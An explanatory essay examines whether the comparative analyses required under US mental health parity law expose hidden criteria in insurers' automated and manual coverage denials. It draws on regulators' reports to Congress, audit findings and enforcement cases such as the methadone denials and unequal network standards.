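# Can mandated documentation expose hidden criteria in automated coverage denials?

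## Parity law, comparative analyses and automated denials

The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 (the parity law) is a US federal law that bars health plans from limiting mental health and addiction care more strictly than medical and surgical care, but does not require them to cover mental health care. In December 2020, Congress required plans that restrict mental health care by non-numerical means, such as prior approval, to document the factors and evidence behind the restriction and show that they are no stricter than those used for other care. This document is called a comparative analysis, and regulators have been able to demand one since February 10, 2021. The Department of Labor later told Congress that every analysis in the first round was insufficient in some way when first submitted.

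Insurers use software for much of the work of deciding claims. Some of it runs on fixed rules and some on trained models. A patient whose claim is denied gets a letter giving a reason, but that may not be the reason the software acted on. One possible remedy is to require insurers to write down their criteria, and the parity duty provides almost six years of experience with that approach.

### How a plan decides what to pay for

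A plan can decide whether to cover a treatment before it starts (prior authorization), during it (concurrent review, typically when a hospital asks for more days) or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Federal rules give the plan 15 days to decide on a request made in advance, 30 days for a bill and 72 hours if the case is urgent, according to the preamble to the parity regulations (Federal Register, 2013). The plan must give a reason for a denial. The patient can appeal and, on appeal, get free copies of the documents relevant to the claim.

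The insurer mostly receives codes for the diagnosis, the procedure and the provider, sometimes with clinical notes attached. It first makes administrative checks, such as whether the person is a member, whether the plan covers the service and whether an authorization is on file. If the request passes, the insurer may still review it for medical necessity, meaning whether this patient needs this treatment at this intensity. A reviewer, often a nurse, compares the notes with written clinical criteria and either approves the request or sends it to a physician, who may deny it.

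An employer that sponsors a health plan seldom administers it. It hires an insurer or an administrator, which may pass mental health claims to a specialist vendor, so two companies with separate software may handle the two kinds of care that parity law compares. The plan is still responsible for the comparative analysis. *EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025), the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's audit of the agency that oversees private employer plans, reports that officials told auditors a plan is not always aware of how an unlawful limit was designed or applied.

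Software can enter at any of these points, and it need not issue a denial in order to cause one.

The simplest automated denial programs apply a fixed rule, such as rejecting a claim if its procedure code is not on the list for the diagnosis. Anyone with access to the rule can read it. Other programs only flag cases for review, using a rule or a statistical score. Reviewers can deny only the cases that reach them, so the criteria for flagging affect who gets denied but never appear in a denial letter.

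Some insurers use a model trained on past patients' records to estimate how many days a person with a given diagnosis, age and living situation will spend in a facility. Staff use the estimate to decide when payment should end. Some of those past patients went home because their insurer had stopped paying, so the estimate reflects past coverage decisions as well as medical need. More recently, language models have begun to read clinical notes, compare them with the criteria and draft a recommendation or the letter. All of these count as automated denial systems, even when a person signs the decision the software suggested.

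Automation can also benefit patients. The Labor Department issued new enforcement guidance in September 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* (2026), one of the guidance's red flags is a plan that automates medical authorizations but handles mental health requests manually. In past investigations, the remedy included extending the automated system to mental health care.

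### The basic test

Under parity law, benefits are compared only with others in the same classification. Regulations define six classifications: inpatient in-network, inpatient out-of-network, outpatient in-network, outpatient out-of-network, emergency care, and prescription drugs.

The parity test for numerical limits is arithmetic. A plan may cap outpatient mental health visits only if visit limits also apply to at least two-thirds of the medical and surgical benefits in the same classification, measured by what the plan expects to pay. The cap may then be no stricter than the level that applies to more than half of those limited benefits. In one example from the Department of Labor's *Self-Compliance Tool*, a 2020 guide for plans and regulators, a plan covers 20 outpatient mental health visits a year but sets no visit limit on medical care, so its cap fails the test. The same calculation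 applies to copayments. In another example, a plan expects to pay $1 million for outpatient medical care, $700,000 of it subject to a copayment, and the copayment is $30 for three-quarters of that $700,000. The plan may charge a copayment for mental health visits, but no more than $30.

This calculation doesn't work for prior authorization, which has no numerical value to test. Such a rule is officially called a nonquantitative treatment limitation, or treatment limitation for short. The category also includes medical necessity standards, step therapy (a cheaper treatment must fail before the plan pays for a more expensive one) and the terms on which clinicians join a network. The legal test for these limitations concerns the reasoning behind them. The processes, strategies, evidentiary standards and other factors that a plan uses for mental health care must be comparable to those it uses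 for medical care, and the plan must apply them no more stringently, both as written and in operation.

The 2013 preamble in the Federal Register states that disparate results alone are not a violation, but the Department of Labor's guide treats them as a warning sign. Its example is a plan that denies 34 percent of concurrent reviews for psychiatric hospital stays and 5 percent for medical ones. Those figures should lead a regulator to examine the review process carefully. The comparative analysis is important because it gives regulators a record of the plan's reasoning, which they must assess to decide whether the plan broke the law.

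### What the document must contain

The statute, *Parity in mental health and substance use disorder benefits* in the U.S. Code, lists five things that a plan must provide on request. In April 2021, the three responsible departments explained these requirements in more detail in the Department of Labor's *FAQs about Mental Health and Substance Use Disorder Parity Implementation* (2021). Suppose a plan requires prior authorization for some medical outpatient services and for intensive outpatient programs for depression, which involve several hours of therapy on several days a week.

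The comparative analysis must begin with the plan's wording of the requirement and a description of every mental health and medical benefit the requirement applies to. Our plan would quote its authorization clause and list the depression programs alongside medical benefits such as drug infusions and advanced imaging.

The next part of the analysis covers the factors, which are the considerations that led the plan to put the limit on these services and not others, such as high variability in cost. Under the FAQs, the analysis should also explain whether any factor weighed more than others, and why.

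The statute also requires plans to define every factor and disclose its evidentiary standards, meaning the threshold or source that gives the factor its content. The FAQs call for exact figures where a definition is numerical. A plan that calls a service "high cost" should state the dollar amount at which the label applies, according to the Department of Labor's guide. The guide's sample definitions treat use of a service as excessive when it is two standard deviations above the average per episode of care, and costs as escalating when they rise by 10 percent or more a year for two years. Another sample treats length of stay as highly variable when 25 percent of patients stay longer than the median for acute hospital episodes. If that median came from the same group of patients, nearly any service would qualify, because about half of any group stays longer than its own median. The definition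 distinguishes between services only if the median comes from a wider group, and a plan that does not say which group has not really disclosed its standard.

The plan must then demonstrate that what it used for mental health care was, as written and in operation, "comparable to" what it used for medical care and was applied "no more stringently". Our plan would need to show that it ran the same cost calculation on medical services and required prior authorization for every one that crossed the threshold. It would also need evidence of how reviewers handle real requests for both types of care. Where the limit depends on individual decisions, the FAQs call for the plan to identify who makes them, when, and with what qualifications. A plan can do this for a nurse or a psychiatrist, but it is less clear what it should write when the effective decision-maker is a model.

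Last, the law requires the plan to state its findings, including any that indicate it is not in compliance. According to the FAQs, the analysis should also be dated and list the names and job titles of the people who took part.

Under the Department of Labor's FAQs, plans should be ready to support their comparative analyses with claims-processing policies, internal testing, samples of covered and denied claims, and any meeting minutes the analyses rely on. The FAQs also describe inadequate responses, such as restating the legal standard or producing a large volume of documents without explaining why each one matters.

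Regulators must request at least 20 analyses a year; EBSA alone has jurisdiction over more than 2 million plans subject to the law, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. State authorities and patients in private employer plans can also request analyses, and a plan may not refuse these patients information needed for a parity analysis on the ground that it is proprietary. If an analysis lacks enough detail to judge, the regulator sends an insufficiency letter that specifies what is missing. If the regulator finds a violation, it issues an initial determination, and the plan has 45 days to propose a correction and supply new analyses. After a final determination of non-compliance, the plan must notify its members within seven days, and the regulator names the plan in a report to Congress. Under the statute, a regulator does not have to find a plan compliant based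 on its analysis alone, so it can accept a document as complete and still examine claims.

These requirements remain law, although the current administration declined to enforce a 2024 rule that added to them. *Trump administration takes on mental health parity* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that a replacement proposal was due by December 2026. The duty to prepare comparative analyses comes from the statute, and the agencies say it stays in effect, according to the law firm AGG in *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset*.

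### No question about goals, and no ban on cost

The statute's five items require a plan to document factors, the evidence that defines them and a comparison, but not the purpose of the limit. The word "strategies" comes closest to requiring a purpose, and the FAQs' request for the reasons behind the weighting of factors comes fairly close. But a plan can satisfy both without naming an objective. It can truthfully report that it reviews services with variable costs and define "variable" by an exact numerical threshold, without disclosing that it chose the threshold to meet a savings target.

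A plan's purpose in setting a limit affects whether the limit is lawful. The 2013 preamble to the regulations, published in the Federal Register, says that a plan's factors cannot be "specifically designed to restrict access" to mental health care. It is odd, then, that the later duty to document does not require plans to state their purpose.

Plans may, however, aim to save money when they restrict care. The Department of Labor's guide lists the cost of treatment and high cost growth among the factors a plan may consider, provided it applies them comparably to both kinds of care. In one of the guide's examples, a panel of medical experts recommends prior authorization for electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, because of cost and safety concerns. That is acceptable if the plan uses the same sort of evidence to define high cost and identify safety concerns when it restricts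 medical treatments.

In automated denials, evidence that an insurer tuned its software to cut spending does not by itself establish a parity violation. There must also be evidence that the tuning affected mental health patients more than other patients. A system that wrongly cuts short both psychiatric and surgical stays by the same hidden standard may fully comply with parity law. A comparative analysis could therefore meet every statutory requirement, and a patient could still not know why coverage ended.

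### Four kinds of hidden criterion

A hidden criterion is a factor that affects denials but is missing from, or misdescribed in, the account given to patients or regulators. Hidden criteria can arise in several ways, and a duty to document affects some of them more than others.

One kind of hidden criterion is an unwritten rule. For example, reviewers on a mental health team might know to refuse a third week of residential treatment, though no guideline mentions weeks. An analysis based on the company's manuals will miss this rule, but a sample of denied claims may well show it.

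Another is a written rule that staff or software apply differently to different patients. For example, a plan's manual may allow longer hospital stays on the treating doctor's judgment, but reviewers accept a surgeon's word and ask a psychiatrist for extra proof. The statute directly addresses this case by requiring plans to analyze limits "in operation", which a plan cannot do if it has never checked its own claims.

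An undisclosed purpose behind a threshold is harder to expose. Suppose a plan flags therapy for review after the twentieth session because that threshold yields the savings in its budget, but in its analysis the plan justifies the number as a sign of unusual use. The number is correct and the program applies it as described, but the analysis omits a misaligned objective, meaning a goal the system actually serves (here, a spending target) that differs from the stated one. Statistics on how evenly the plan applies the threshold would not reveal that goal, though an email from the week when someone chose the number might.

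The last kind is a proxy learned by a model, a variable it uses because that variable happened to predict the right answer in past data. For example, a length-of-stay model can give weight to a patient's ZIP code because people in some districts left the hospital early when their coverage ran out. Nobody at the insurer chose this, and perhaps nobody knows about it, so the employee who writes the comparative analysis can describe the system honestly but incorrectly. Asking for a better-written analysis will not help much, because finding the proxy requires testing the model or examining its results.

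Mandated documentation could therefore expose hidden criteria in two ways. The document itself might reveal the criterion that drives the denials. If it does not, the duty to produce it might still lead someone to the criterion, through a regulator's follow-up demand, a review of claims files, or a compliance officer who tries to fill in the form and finds that no one at the vendor can explain where a number came from.

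## What regulators found when they asked for the analyses

Two federal agencies review comparative analyses. The Employee Benefits Security Administration (EBSA), part of the Department of Labor, oversees private employer plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees state and local government plans, as well as insurers in the few states that do not enforce parity law themselves. The law requires annual reports to Congress on these reviews. Four have appeared, in January 2022, July 2023, January 2025 and early 2026.

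Every first submission in the 2022 report was insufficient. In July 2023, the Department of Labor and its partner departments reported the same result for both EBSA and CMS, although the wording for EBSA in an appendix is "nearly all". CMS again received no first submission that it considered sufficient between August 2023 and July 2025, according to *Mental health parity compliance continues to challenge employer health plans* (2026), a summary of the fourth report by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte.

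### The counts

The table shows how many letters each agency sent at each of the four stages of a review. The figures up to September 2022 come from the Department of Labor's July 2023 report. Those for the following year come from the *2024 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2025) by the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury. The latest figures come from McDermott Will & Schulte.

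| Agency and period | Requests | Insufficiency letters | Initial determinations | Final determinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBSA, Feb 2021 to Oct 2021 | 157 | 86 | 31 | 0 |
| EBSA, Nov 2021 to July 2022 | 25 | 52 | 22 | 3 |
| EBSA, Aug 2022 to July 2023 | 17 | 45 | 13 | 0 |
| EBSA, Aug 2023 to July 2025 | 42 | 14 | 25 | 5 |
| **EBSA, all periods** | **241** | **197** | **91** | **8** |
| CMS, Feb 2021 to Sept 1, 2022 | 26 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
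| CMS, Sept 2, 2022 to July 2023 | 22 | 10 | 19 | 3 |
| CMS, Aug 2023 to July 2025 | 43 | 62 | 9 | 10 |
| **CMS, all periods** | **91** | **107** | **43** | **18** |

The July 2023 report gives figures for its own nine months and running totals from February 2021 to July 2022. Over the full period, EBSA sent 182 requests and 138 insufficiency letters, and issued 53 initial and 3 final determinations. The first row of the table is these totals minus the second row, so it may differ by a few letters from the January 2022 report. Adding the running totals to the first report's figures would count most of 2021 twice.

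The periods also differ in length. In the two years from August 2023 through July 2025, the two agencies together sent 85 requests and 76 insufficiency letters, and issued 34 initial and 15 final determinations (Crowell & Moring, *Tri-Agencies Release Fourth Mental Health Parity Report to Congress*, 2026). In the preceding period of about a year, they sent 39 requests and 55 insufficiency letters, and issued 32 initial and 3 final determinations (Crowell & Moring, *Tri-Agencies Release Third Mental Health Parity Report to Congress*). Per year, requests rose slightly, initial determinations fell by almost half, and final determinations more than doubled from a very low base.

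Dividing insufficiency letters by requests does not give a failure rate, because the two counts can cover different requests. EBSA sent 52 insufficiency letters but made only 25 requests in the nine months to July 2022, because many of the letters concerned requests from the year before. Nor does each request or letter correspond to one limitation. EBSA's 182 requests covered more than 450 limitations, whereas CMS's latest 62 insufficiency letters concerned only 43. The letters are also not independent, since EBSA often writes to many clients of the same administrator. One investigation, into an administrator that denied claims for drug tests, led to requests to 30 plans.

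CMS and EBSA count limitations differently. If a plan applies the same prior authorization rule to two classifications of benefits, CMS counts two "distinct" limitations and EBSA counts one "unique" limitation. The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury noted that EBSA's count of 22 limitations for 2022–23 would have been more than 50 if the agency had counted by classification, plan and product.

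EBSA also counts the plans and people that benefited from corrections. It told the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that its work from February 2021 to July 2024 had expanded access for more than 22 million people in more than 74,000 plans. For August 2023 to July 2025, the passage quoted in BenefitsLink's *2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2026) gives more than 18 million people and more than 39,000 plans. The periods overlap by a year, so the figures cannot be added. They include everyone in the corrected plans, and most of those people will never have had a claim that the limit affected.

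### What the analyses lacked

In the first year, many plans told the departments that they "had not started preparing their comparative analyses", according to the first report, as quoted by HealthLeaders. An official at AHIP, the insurers' trade group, pointed out that insurers began receiving requests just over three months after the requirement became law.

The 2023 report from the Department of Labor describes one of these plans that eventually submitted an analysis. In August 2021, EBSA asked North Shore Healthcare's plan, which covered almost 1,000 people, for its analysis of prior authorization for outpatient care. The plan missed two deadlines. EBSA issued an initial determination in January 2022, and the plan submitted an analysis in March. The analysis did not list all the outpatient services that needed authorization, define the factors, or include evidence that the plan applied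 them comparably. EBSA issued a final determination in May.

An analysis written after the regulator's request is also weak because the limit may be many years old and the people who chose it may have left. EBSA thought that many plans were using the analysis to justify longstanding practices they had adopted without considering parity. A health plan run by Colorado University Graduate Medical Education told CMS that much of the history it needed was inaccessible or had never been written down. Another plan in the same position could write down plausible reasons that nobody had acted on, and its analysis would look better to a reviewer than that admission.

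The most common weakness in the analyses that did exist was naming a factor without meaningfully defining it. Many plans gave "risk of fraud, waste, or abuse" as a reason for requiring prior authorization and defined it as any benefit that their fraud division had identified. They did not explain how the division identified those benefits, or whether it looked at medical care in the same way. "High cost" often came without a dollar figure or formula. Definitions like these can easily hide a criterion, because the actual test is whatever the fraud division or the cost department does.

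Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas gave CMS seven factors for deciding which out-of-network outpatient services needed prior authorization, including an increased risk of misuse, overuse or fraud. The insurer first told CMS that it used no quantitative measures. CMS's questions led it to disclose, after an initial determination, that it did examine data for statistical outliers, but it did not define an outlier. It also mentioned other factors, such as "market conditions or populations", without explaining how it measured them. The insurer eventually supplied the missing definitions and sources, and CMS had no further concerns about the coverage under review.

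FirstCare Health Plans, another Texas insurer, told CMS that it used a cost-benefit analysis with six factors to decide which outpatient services should undergo concurrent review. When CMS asked for more information, the insurer sent a second analysis with five different factors. At least one of those lists must have been an incomplete or wrong account of how the insurer made its decision. This seems to me more worrying than a missing dollar figure, though I would expect the same result if an employee had to reconstruct an old decision and guessed.

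When plans named evidence, they often described it too vaguely for anyone to check, citing only "industry publications", "medical journals" or "internal analysis". In analyses of what they pay clinicians, plans often cited a public benchmark such as Medicare's rates. Almost all plans then applied varying markups to the benchmark without adequately explaining them. The starting rates for mental health care were quite often lower, relative to the benchmark, than those for medical care. The documented benchmark was the same for both kinds of care, so the difference came from the markups that plans had not adequately explained.

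Many analyses contained no real comparison. Some listed the same factors for mental health and medical care and concluded that the plan complied because "the factors are the same". Others listed the services of each kind that needed prior authorization and offered the two lists as proof of equal treatment. A plan could produce those lists even if it required prior authorization for every mental health service that met its cost threshold but only a handful of the medical services that did. To rule this out, a regulator needs to know which services met the threshold but did not need prior authorization.

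Plans that use separate companies for medical and mental health care had particular trouble. The Pipefitters Union Local No. 537 fund in Boston sent EBSA one account from its medical claims processor and another from its unrelated mental health processor. The two accounts listed different factors, and nobody had compared them. Both agencies still reported this problem in the fourth report, according to the consultancy Mercer's *Trump administration puts its stamp on mental health parity* (2026).

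The last recurring gap concerned how limits work in operation. Many analyses described a review process in general terms and had no data on its results. When plans did include figures, they often failed to explain the inputs or the calculation, and they discussed similarities between the two kinds of care but not the differences. Plans and insurers were able to get such data, and they routinely compiled denial rates, appeal rates and decision times after CMS issued initial determinations. Some added how often appeals succeeded and how many days reviewers approved. The Department of Labor reported that EBSA found such figures sometimes resolved its concerns. These figures also depend less on the author's understanding of the software than any other part of an analysis, because a denial rate includes the effect of a rule whether or not anyone has described it.

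### What a failed analysis proves

The limit behind an insufficient analysis may be fair and badly described, openly unfair, or the product of a criterion that nobody has disclosed.

Of CMS's first 15 initial determinations, 13 were for insufficient written analyses and 2 were for limits that applied only to mental health care. The Department of Labor's 2023 report describes two limits of the second kind. One insurer would continue paying for a stay only if progress was evident, and could end coverage if the patient did not improve significantly. A plan for medical trainees required the treatment facility to certify that the patient had completed all the necessary care available there. Both companies later reviewed their own claims and reported no denials based on these rules. Reviewers had found these unequal criteria in writing, but a hidden criterion is harder to find because it causes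 denials without being written down.

EBSA's determinations had a similar mix. Of the 22 it issued in the nine months to July 2022, 14 cited a plan or insurer for having no analysis or failing to fix a deficient one, as did all three of its final determinations. The Pipefitters fund was also cited for an unequal rule in its plan documents, which imposed a harsher penalty on patients who failed to get prior authorization for inpatient mental health care.

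By then EBSA had made initial findings against 76 limitations. About half were outright exclusions, such as refusing to cover a standard behavioral therapy for autism, medication for opioid addiction, or nutritional counseling for eating disorders. Ten concerned prior authorization and two concerned concurrent review, the points at which claims software is most likely to influence a decision about an individual patient. Exclusions are easier to establish because an investigator can often find them by reading the plan. The small number of findings about individual review could mean that these processes are fairer, or only that they are harder to investigate.

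Some analyses that were initially insufficient described lawful limits. By September 2022, CMS had completed 11 reviews from its first year, and four ended with no finding of non-compliance, although every analysis had been insufficient when submitted. EBSA officials likewise told the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General that an incomplete analysis does not necessarily mean that a violation is restricting access to care, and that they considered it less urgent than a violation that does. If every plan's first submission is insufficient, a regulator cannot use that result to distinguish plans that are hiding something from plans that wrote their analyses poorly.

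In one case, CMS did find unequal treatment in the numbers in an analysis. Two Humana companies in Texas described how they judged whether their networks had enough clinicians and hospitals. In urban areas, they required a mental health provider within 50 or 60 miles, but a medical provider within 30. They considered one inpatient psychiatric facility enough for 45,000 members, while every medical category allowed no more than 26,000 members per provider. CMS reasoned that the insurers could therefore declare the mental health network full and turn away a psychiatric provider when they would still admit a medical one. The insurers supplied these thresholds only after CMS asked for more information, and they did not adequately explain where the figures came from. CMS could still order them to change the standards, because it could show that the thresholds were unequal without knowing the motive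 for them.

These findings cannot be used to estimate a rate for all health plans, because EBSA did not choose plans at random. It asked for analyses where plan provisions looked problematic, and found leads in complaints, press reports and lawsuits. CMS also picked most of its cases on signs of risk, but in 2022 it added a random selection of insurers in the states where it enforces the law directly. All 21 analyses it requested that year were insufficient at first, including those from the randomly chosen insurers. This is weak evidence that the problem extends beyond insurers that showed signs of risk, because only five insurers received requests in that round and only some of them were chosen at random.

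### EBSA's fall to 14 insufficiency letters

EBSA sent about ten insufficiency letters a month in the first period, fewer than four a month in 2022–23, and about one every seven weeks between August 2023 and July 2025. New requests, however, rose from 17 in one year to 42 over two years.

EBSA gave two reasons for the decline. Many plans removed a limit or exclusion before the agency had found their analysis insufficient, according to Crowell & Moring. Mercer reported that EBSA also attributed part of the decline to some analyses being more detailed.

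General improvement seems unlikely, since CMS saw no marked improvement in 2024 and 2025 and sent 62 insufficiency letters, more than four times as many as EBSA. Summaries of the fourth report differ on the quality of the first submissions EBSA received, though in both accounts good ones were not the norm. The benefits broker NFP's *Departments Release 2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2026) reports that neither EBSA nor CMS found any sufficient, while McDermott Will & Schulte attribute that finding to CMS alone and report that EBSA still saw "many" deficient ones.

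The explanation about removed limits is more convincing because the two agencies asked about different things. Vorys' *2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress*, another law firm's summary, groups exclusions with special limits on particular treatments. Together these made up 57.1 percent of EBSA's requests and 2.3 percent of CMS's. Prior authorization made up 37.2 percent of CMS's requests and 2.6 percent of EBSA's. A plan can delete an exclusion with an amendment, but it is much less likely to abandon prior authorization, so it has to keep explaining that requirement.

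Some of the fall in insufficiency letters probably came from changes at EBSA rather than in how plans behaved. EBSA sent most of its requests in 2021 and kept issuing insufficiency letters in those cases for years. As the cases closed, the number of letters would have dropped even if new analyses were as poor as the old ones. EBSA also warned in 2023 that it might give plans fewer chances to supplement an analysis before it issued a determination. Consistent with that warning, it issued 25 initial determinations in the latest period, more than its insufficiency letters. It also had fewer resources. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that temporary funding had supported 117 of EBSA's 326 frontline staff, and Crowell & Moring report that this funding ended in December 2024.

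If plans mostly respond by dropping a limit, patients benefit, but the public doesn't learn why the limit existed. One plan with around 1,000 members dropped a limit twice. It first excluded a behavioral therapy for autism and had no explanation for the exclusion. The plan removed the exclusion after an initial determination, but when EBSA checked whether it was paying claims, it found that the plan had put them on hold while preparing a new requirement to review providers' notes and a treatment plan. EBSA asked for a comparative analysis of the new requirement. The plan dropped the requirement and processed the claims, but never produced the analysis. In this case, the duty to document made the limits harder to keep but did not reveal the plan's reasons for them.

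### What follows an inadequate analysis

In February 2025 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General published its audit of EBSA's enforcement from February 2021 to July 2024. EBSA cannot fine a plan for violating parity law, and federal law bars it from bringing parity enforcement actions against insurers, even when the insurer designed the limit. It can press a plan to correct a violation, but the formal process ends with the final determination and subsequent notices, even if the plan has corrected nothing. EBSA can then continue to pursue the violation by other means.

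One of those means is a tax the Treasury can charge an employer of $100 a day for each person affected by a parity violation, or $100,000 a day for 1,000 people. EBSA had never referred a plan for this tax. Officials told the auditors that the employer taxed may not be responsible for the violation, and that a very large bill might lead an employer to stop covering mental health care, which federal law does not require it to cover. These are reasonable objections to using the tax often, but they do not explain why EBSA had never sought it against even a clearly uncooperative employer.

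Since the documentation duty began, EBSA had not formally referred any case about a treatment limitation to the Labor Department's lawyers for litigation. EBSA replied that the lack of referrals was misleading because those lawyers work on investigations from the start and a formal referral is only an internal step. Health plans, however, would still have seen no lawsuit over a treatment limitation.

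Plans' behavior was consistent with weak incentives. EBSA sent insufficiency letters about 418 limitations and received no response for 267 of them (64 percent). For the other 151, a response took 102 days on average. Some plans may have dropped the limitation instead of answering, but the audit does not break down the 267 by reason. Officials also told the auditors that some plans seemed to respond slowly or partially on purpose, possibly because they knew they would get several more chances. Plans, in turn, complained that the guidance was unclear.

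EBSA took an average of 393 days to decide whether to issue a final determination on the 81 analyses for which it had made that decision. The auditors estimated that EBSA's own timetable allowed 238 days, or 338 with extensions and a second insufficiency letter. The fastest reviews took 41 days, and the slowest final determination took 1,065. The average probably understates the delay because it leaves out reviews that were still open. As of July 2022, EBSA was still trying to get adequate information on about 127 of the 217 separate limitations it had asked about in its first nine months.

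A patient whose insurer stops paying for a hospital stay needs an answer within days. A year-long review can help later patients and sometimes recover money for earlier ones, but it cannot keep that patient in treatment. The insurer may also have replaced or retrained its model several times before the regulator reaches a conclusion about the version in the analysis.

EBSA's defense was that persuasion reaches more people than penalties do. By July 2022, 104 plans and insurers had agreed to changes, and 59 of them had received a request for an analysis but no initial determination. The agency often approaches an administrator that serves many plans. In one case in the fourth report, NFP writes, an administrator removed an exclusion of autism therapy from its template documents, notified 97 plans and reprocessed 1,407 denied claims worth more than $1.05 million. A fine on one employer probably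 would not have achieved as much. But such cooperation depends on the administrator's goodwill. The company in the drug-testing case corrected one plan and refused to correct the other 30, and the full correction took 33 months.

Health department officials told the auditors that CMS can fine the public employer plans it oversees if they remain out of compliance after a final determination. CMS has issued 18 final determinations and EBSA has issued 8, even though CMS oversees far fewer plans (about 91,000, plus a few dozen insurers, compared with EBSA's roughly 2.6 million). CMS had only 15 investigators in 2022. EBSA officials acknowledged that plans are willing to do more for an agency that can fine them.

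The agencies differ in more than the threat of a fine. CMS gave plans one chance to add information in 2022, and later up to two, whereas EBSA went back to plans repeatedly. CMS also held meetings at the start of each review to explain what it wanted. Any of these differences could account for its higher number of final determinations. The power to fine has clearly not improved first submissions, since CMS reported none that was sufficient. CMS can fine a plan only after a final determination, so a plan risks no more by sending a poor first submission to CMS than to EBSA.

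CMS's recent final determinations addressed plans' review practices as well as missing paperwork. According to Crowell & Moring, the agency found that several plans reviewed inpatient mental health stays earlier or more often than comparable medical stays and authorized shorter periods at a time. CMS ordered the plans to align their criteria and, in some cases, to remedy past claims.

State regulators can act against the insurers that EBSA cannot reach. Crowell & Moring write that states can impose extensive monetary penalties and that state enforcement is growing as the federal approach becomes more restrained. However, the size of a state fine is weak evidence of hidden criteria, because a state can fine an insurer for failing to file an adequate analysis without examining any denied claims. A fine is evidence of unequal treatment only if the order imposing it is based on the insurer's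 standards or on how it handled patients' claims.

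## The case that documentation exposes hidden criteria

Supporters of the documentation duty expect little from a plan's first submission and point instead to the better results that follow a regulator's questions. Plans have paid claims they had wrongly denied and dropped limits they could not defend. In 2023 the Department of Labor called comparative analyses "an opportunity for plans and issuers to think carefully and deeply" about how they limit mental health care.

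### Why writing a rule down might expose it

The argument starts from the fact that an insurer can usually find out why its software flags a claim, but a regulator or a patient cannot. An information-forcing rule penalizes the party that has the information for withholding it. Under parity law, the plan must show that its limit is comparable, and a regulator can find a plan in violation simply for failing to explain itself, without first proving what the real criterion was.

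Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out a broader theory in their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*. Governments usually tell firms either which equipment and procedures to use or what result to achieve. Coglianese and Lazer studied laws that instead require firms to examine their own operations for points where they could harm the public and plan what to do about them. A food processor, for example, has to work out where contamination could enter its production line. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach can work when firms differ too much for one rule to suit them all and regulators have trouble monitoring results. Prior authorization fits that description fairly well, since EBSA oversees more than two million plans and a denial rate alone does not show whether a plan's reasoning was fair. Coglianese and Lazer also cautioned that people disagree about what good management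 is, and that regulators have to be involved at several stages of a firm's work.

Under this theory, a health plan employee who must explain why intensive therapy needs prior authorization has to ask colleagues for the reason, and may find that nobody has one. If the plan submits an explanation anyway, an investigator can use any gap or contradiction in it to decide which files to request. The explanation also commits the plan to any threshold it states, because the investigator can compare that threshold with the claims the plan paid. A plan that realizes it cannot justify the requirement may drop it rather than wait for a formal finding.

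This sequence can produce revelation, in which someone learns of a criterion they did not know about. It can also produce leverage, in which a plan changes a limit to avoid having to defend it, even if nobody learns why the limit existed. Leverage may be just as good for a patient waiting for treatment. But a regulator cannot press a plan over a rule nobody has noticed, so finding hidden criteria in software depends on revelation.

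### A test that one company never ran

One company in the Department of Labor's 2023 report was both an insurer and an administrator of employers' plans, and covered more than 24,000 people. It required prior authorization for some outpatient medical and mental health care. Its outpatient category included services between a hospital stay and an office visit, such as home health care for medical patients and intensive outpatient programs for mental health patients. After evaluating its medical services against a set of named factors, the company stopped requiring prior authorization for the intermediate ones, but it kept the requirement for mental health services.

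EBSA's San Francisco office noticed inconsistencies when it read the company's comparative analysis. The company acknowledged that it had never evaluated outpatient mental health services against those factors. After receiving an insufficiency letter, it submitted a correction plan and changed its claims system to stop requiring prior authorization for intensive outpatient mental health care. EBSA then reviewed claims to find out whether the requirement had harmed any patients.

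A patient might have learned from a denial letter that her program needed approval and which clinical guideline the reviewer had used, but she would not have learned that the company had lifted the same requirement for home health care or that it had never run the same test on her program. The comparison that the statute requires exposed this omission, since the medical and mental health halves of the analysis might each have looked complete alone.

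The hidden criterion was the kind in which a company applies a written rule differently to different patients. The company used the factors in its analysis to decide which medical services needed approval, but not which mental health services did. The old requirement for mental health services apparently survived because nobody had reconsidered it. The documentation duty exposed the criterion, though not quite in the way the theory predicts. The company wrote the analysis without correcting the problem, and nothing changed until an investigator read it critically.

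There is little evidence that plans find such problems without an investigator. The Department of Labor's report mentions two insurers that began reviewing and updating their analyses every year, but it lists them among the results of federal enforcement. Supporters can fairly reply that enforcement reports would miss most cases of this sort, because a plan that discovers an indefensible rule while drafting its analysis can delete the rule without any regulator finding out. That surely happens sometimes, but it cannot have been common in the early years, when many plans had not begun their analyses.

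### Following up a gap

A request for an analysis can also expose a practice that contradicts the plan's own terms. The January 2025 report by the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury describes an insurer whose plans covered methadone for opioid addiction, but which denied the claims as though the plans excluded it. After EBSA's Philadelphia office requested a comparative analysis, the insurer acknowledged that the denials were incorrect. EBSA helped it identify more than 800 wrongly denied claims, and the insurer then paid them all and removed the exclusion from its claims processing.

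Anyone reading the plan documents would have concluded that the plans covered methadone, so the real criterion existed only in how the insurer handled claims. The departments did not say what prompted the request. If EBSA had no prior complaint, this is the best example from parity enforcement of a request exposing an unwritten rule in a claims operation. If a patient or clinic had already reported the denials, the request mainly forced the insurer to admit and count them.

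Exact definitions can also expose standards that sound equal but treat medical and mental health care unequally. One plan judged whether its network was large enough by requiring one provider for every 2,000 members. It could truthfully have written that it used the same ratio for both kinds of care, but it applied the ratio to each medical specialty separately and to all mental health clinicians as a single group. A plan with 20,000 members that tracked ten medical specialties this way would need 100 medical specialists but only 10 mental health clinicians.

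EBSA found problems like this through full investigations, in which it interviewed officials and analyzed claims as well as reading comparative analyses. One investigation concerned a national insurer whose medical network had gaps in nine states. The insurer wrote plans to recruit more specialists there, even in places that had missed its target by less than one percentage point. It wrote no recruitment plans for its mental health network, although that network had gaps in 25 states, and in several of them fewer than 20 percent of members were close enough to certain types of provider.

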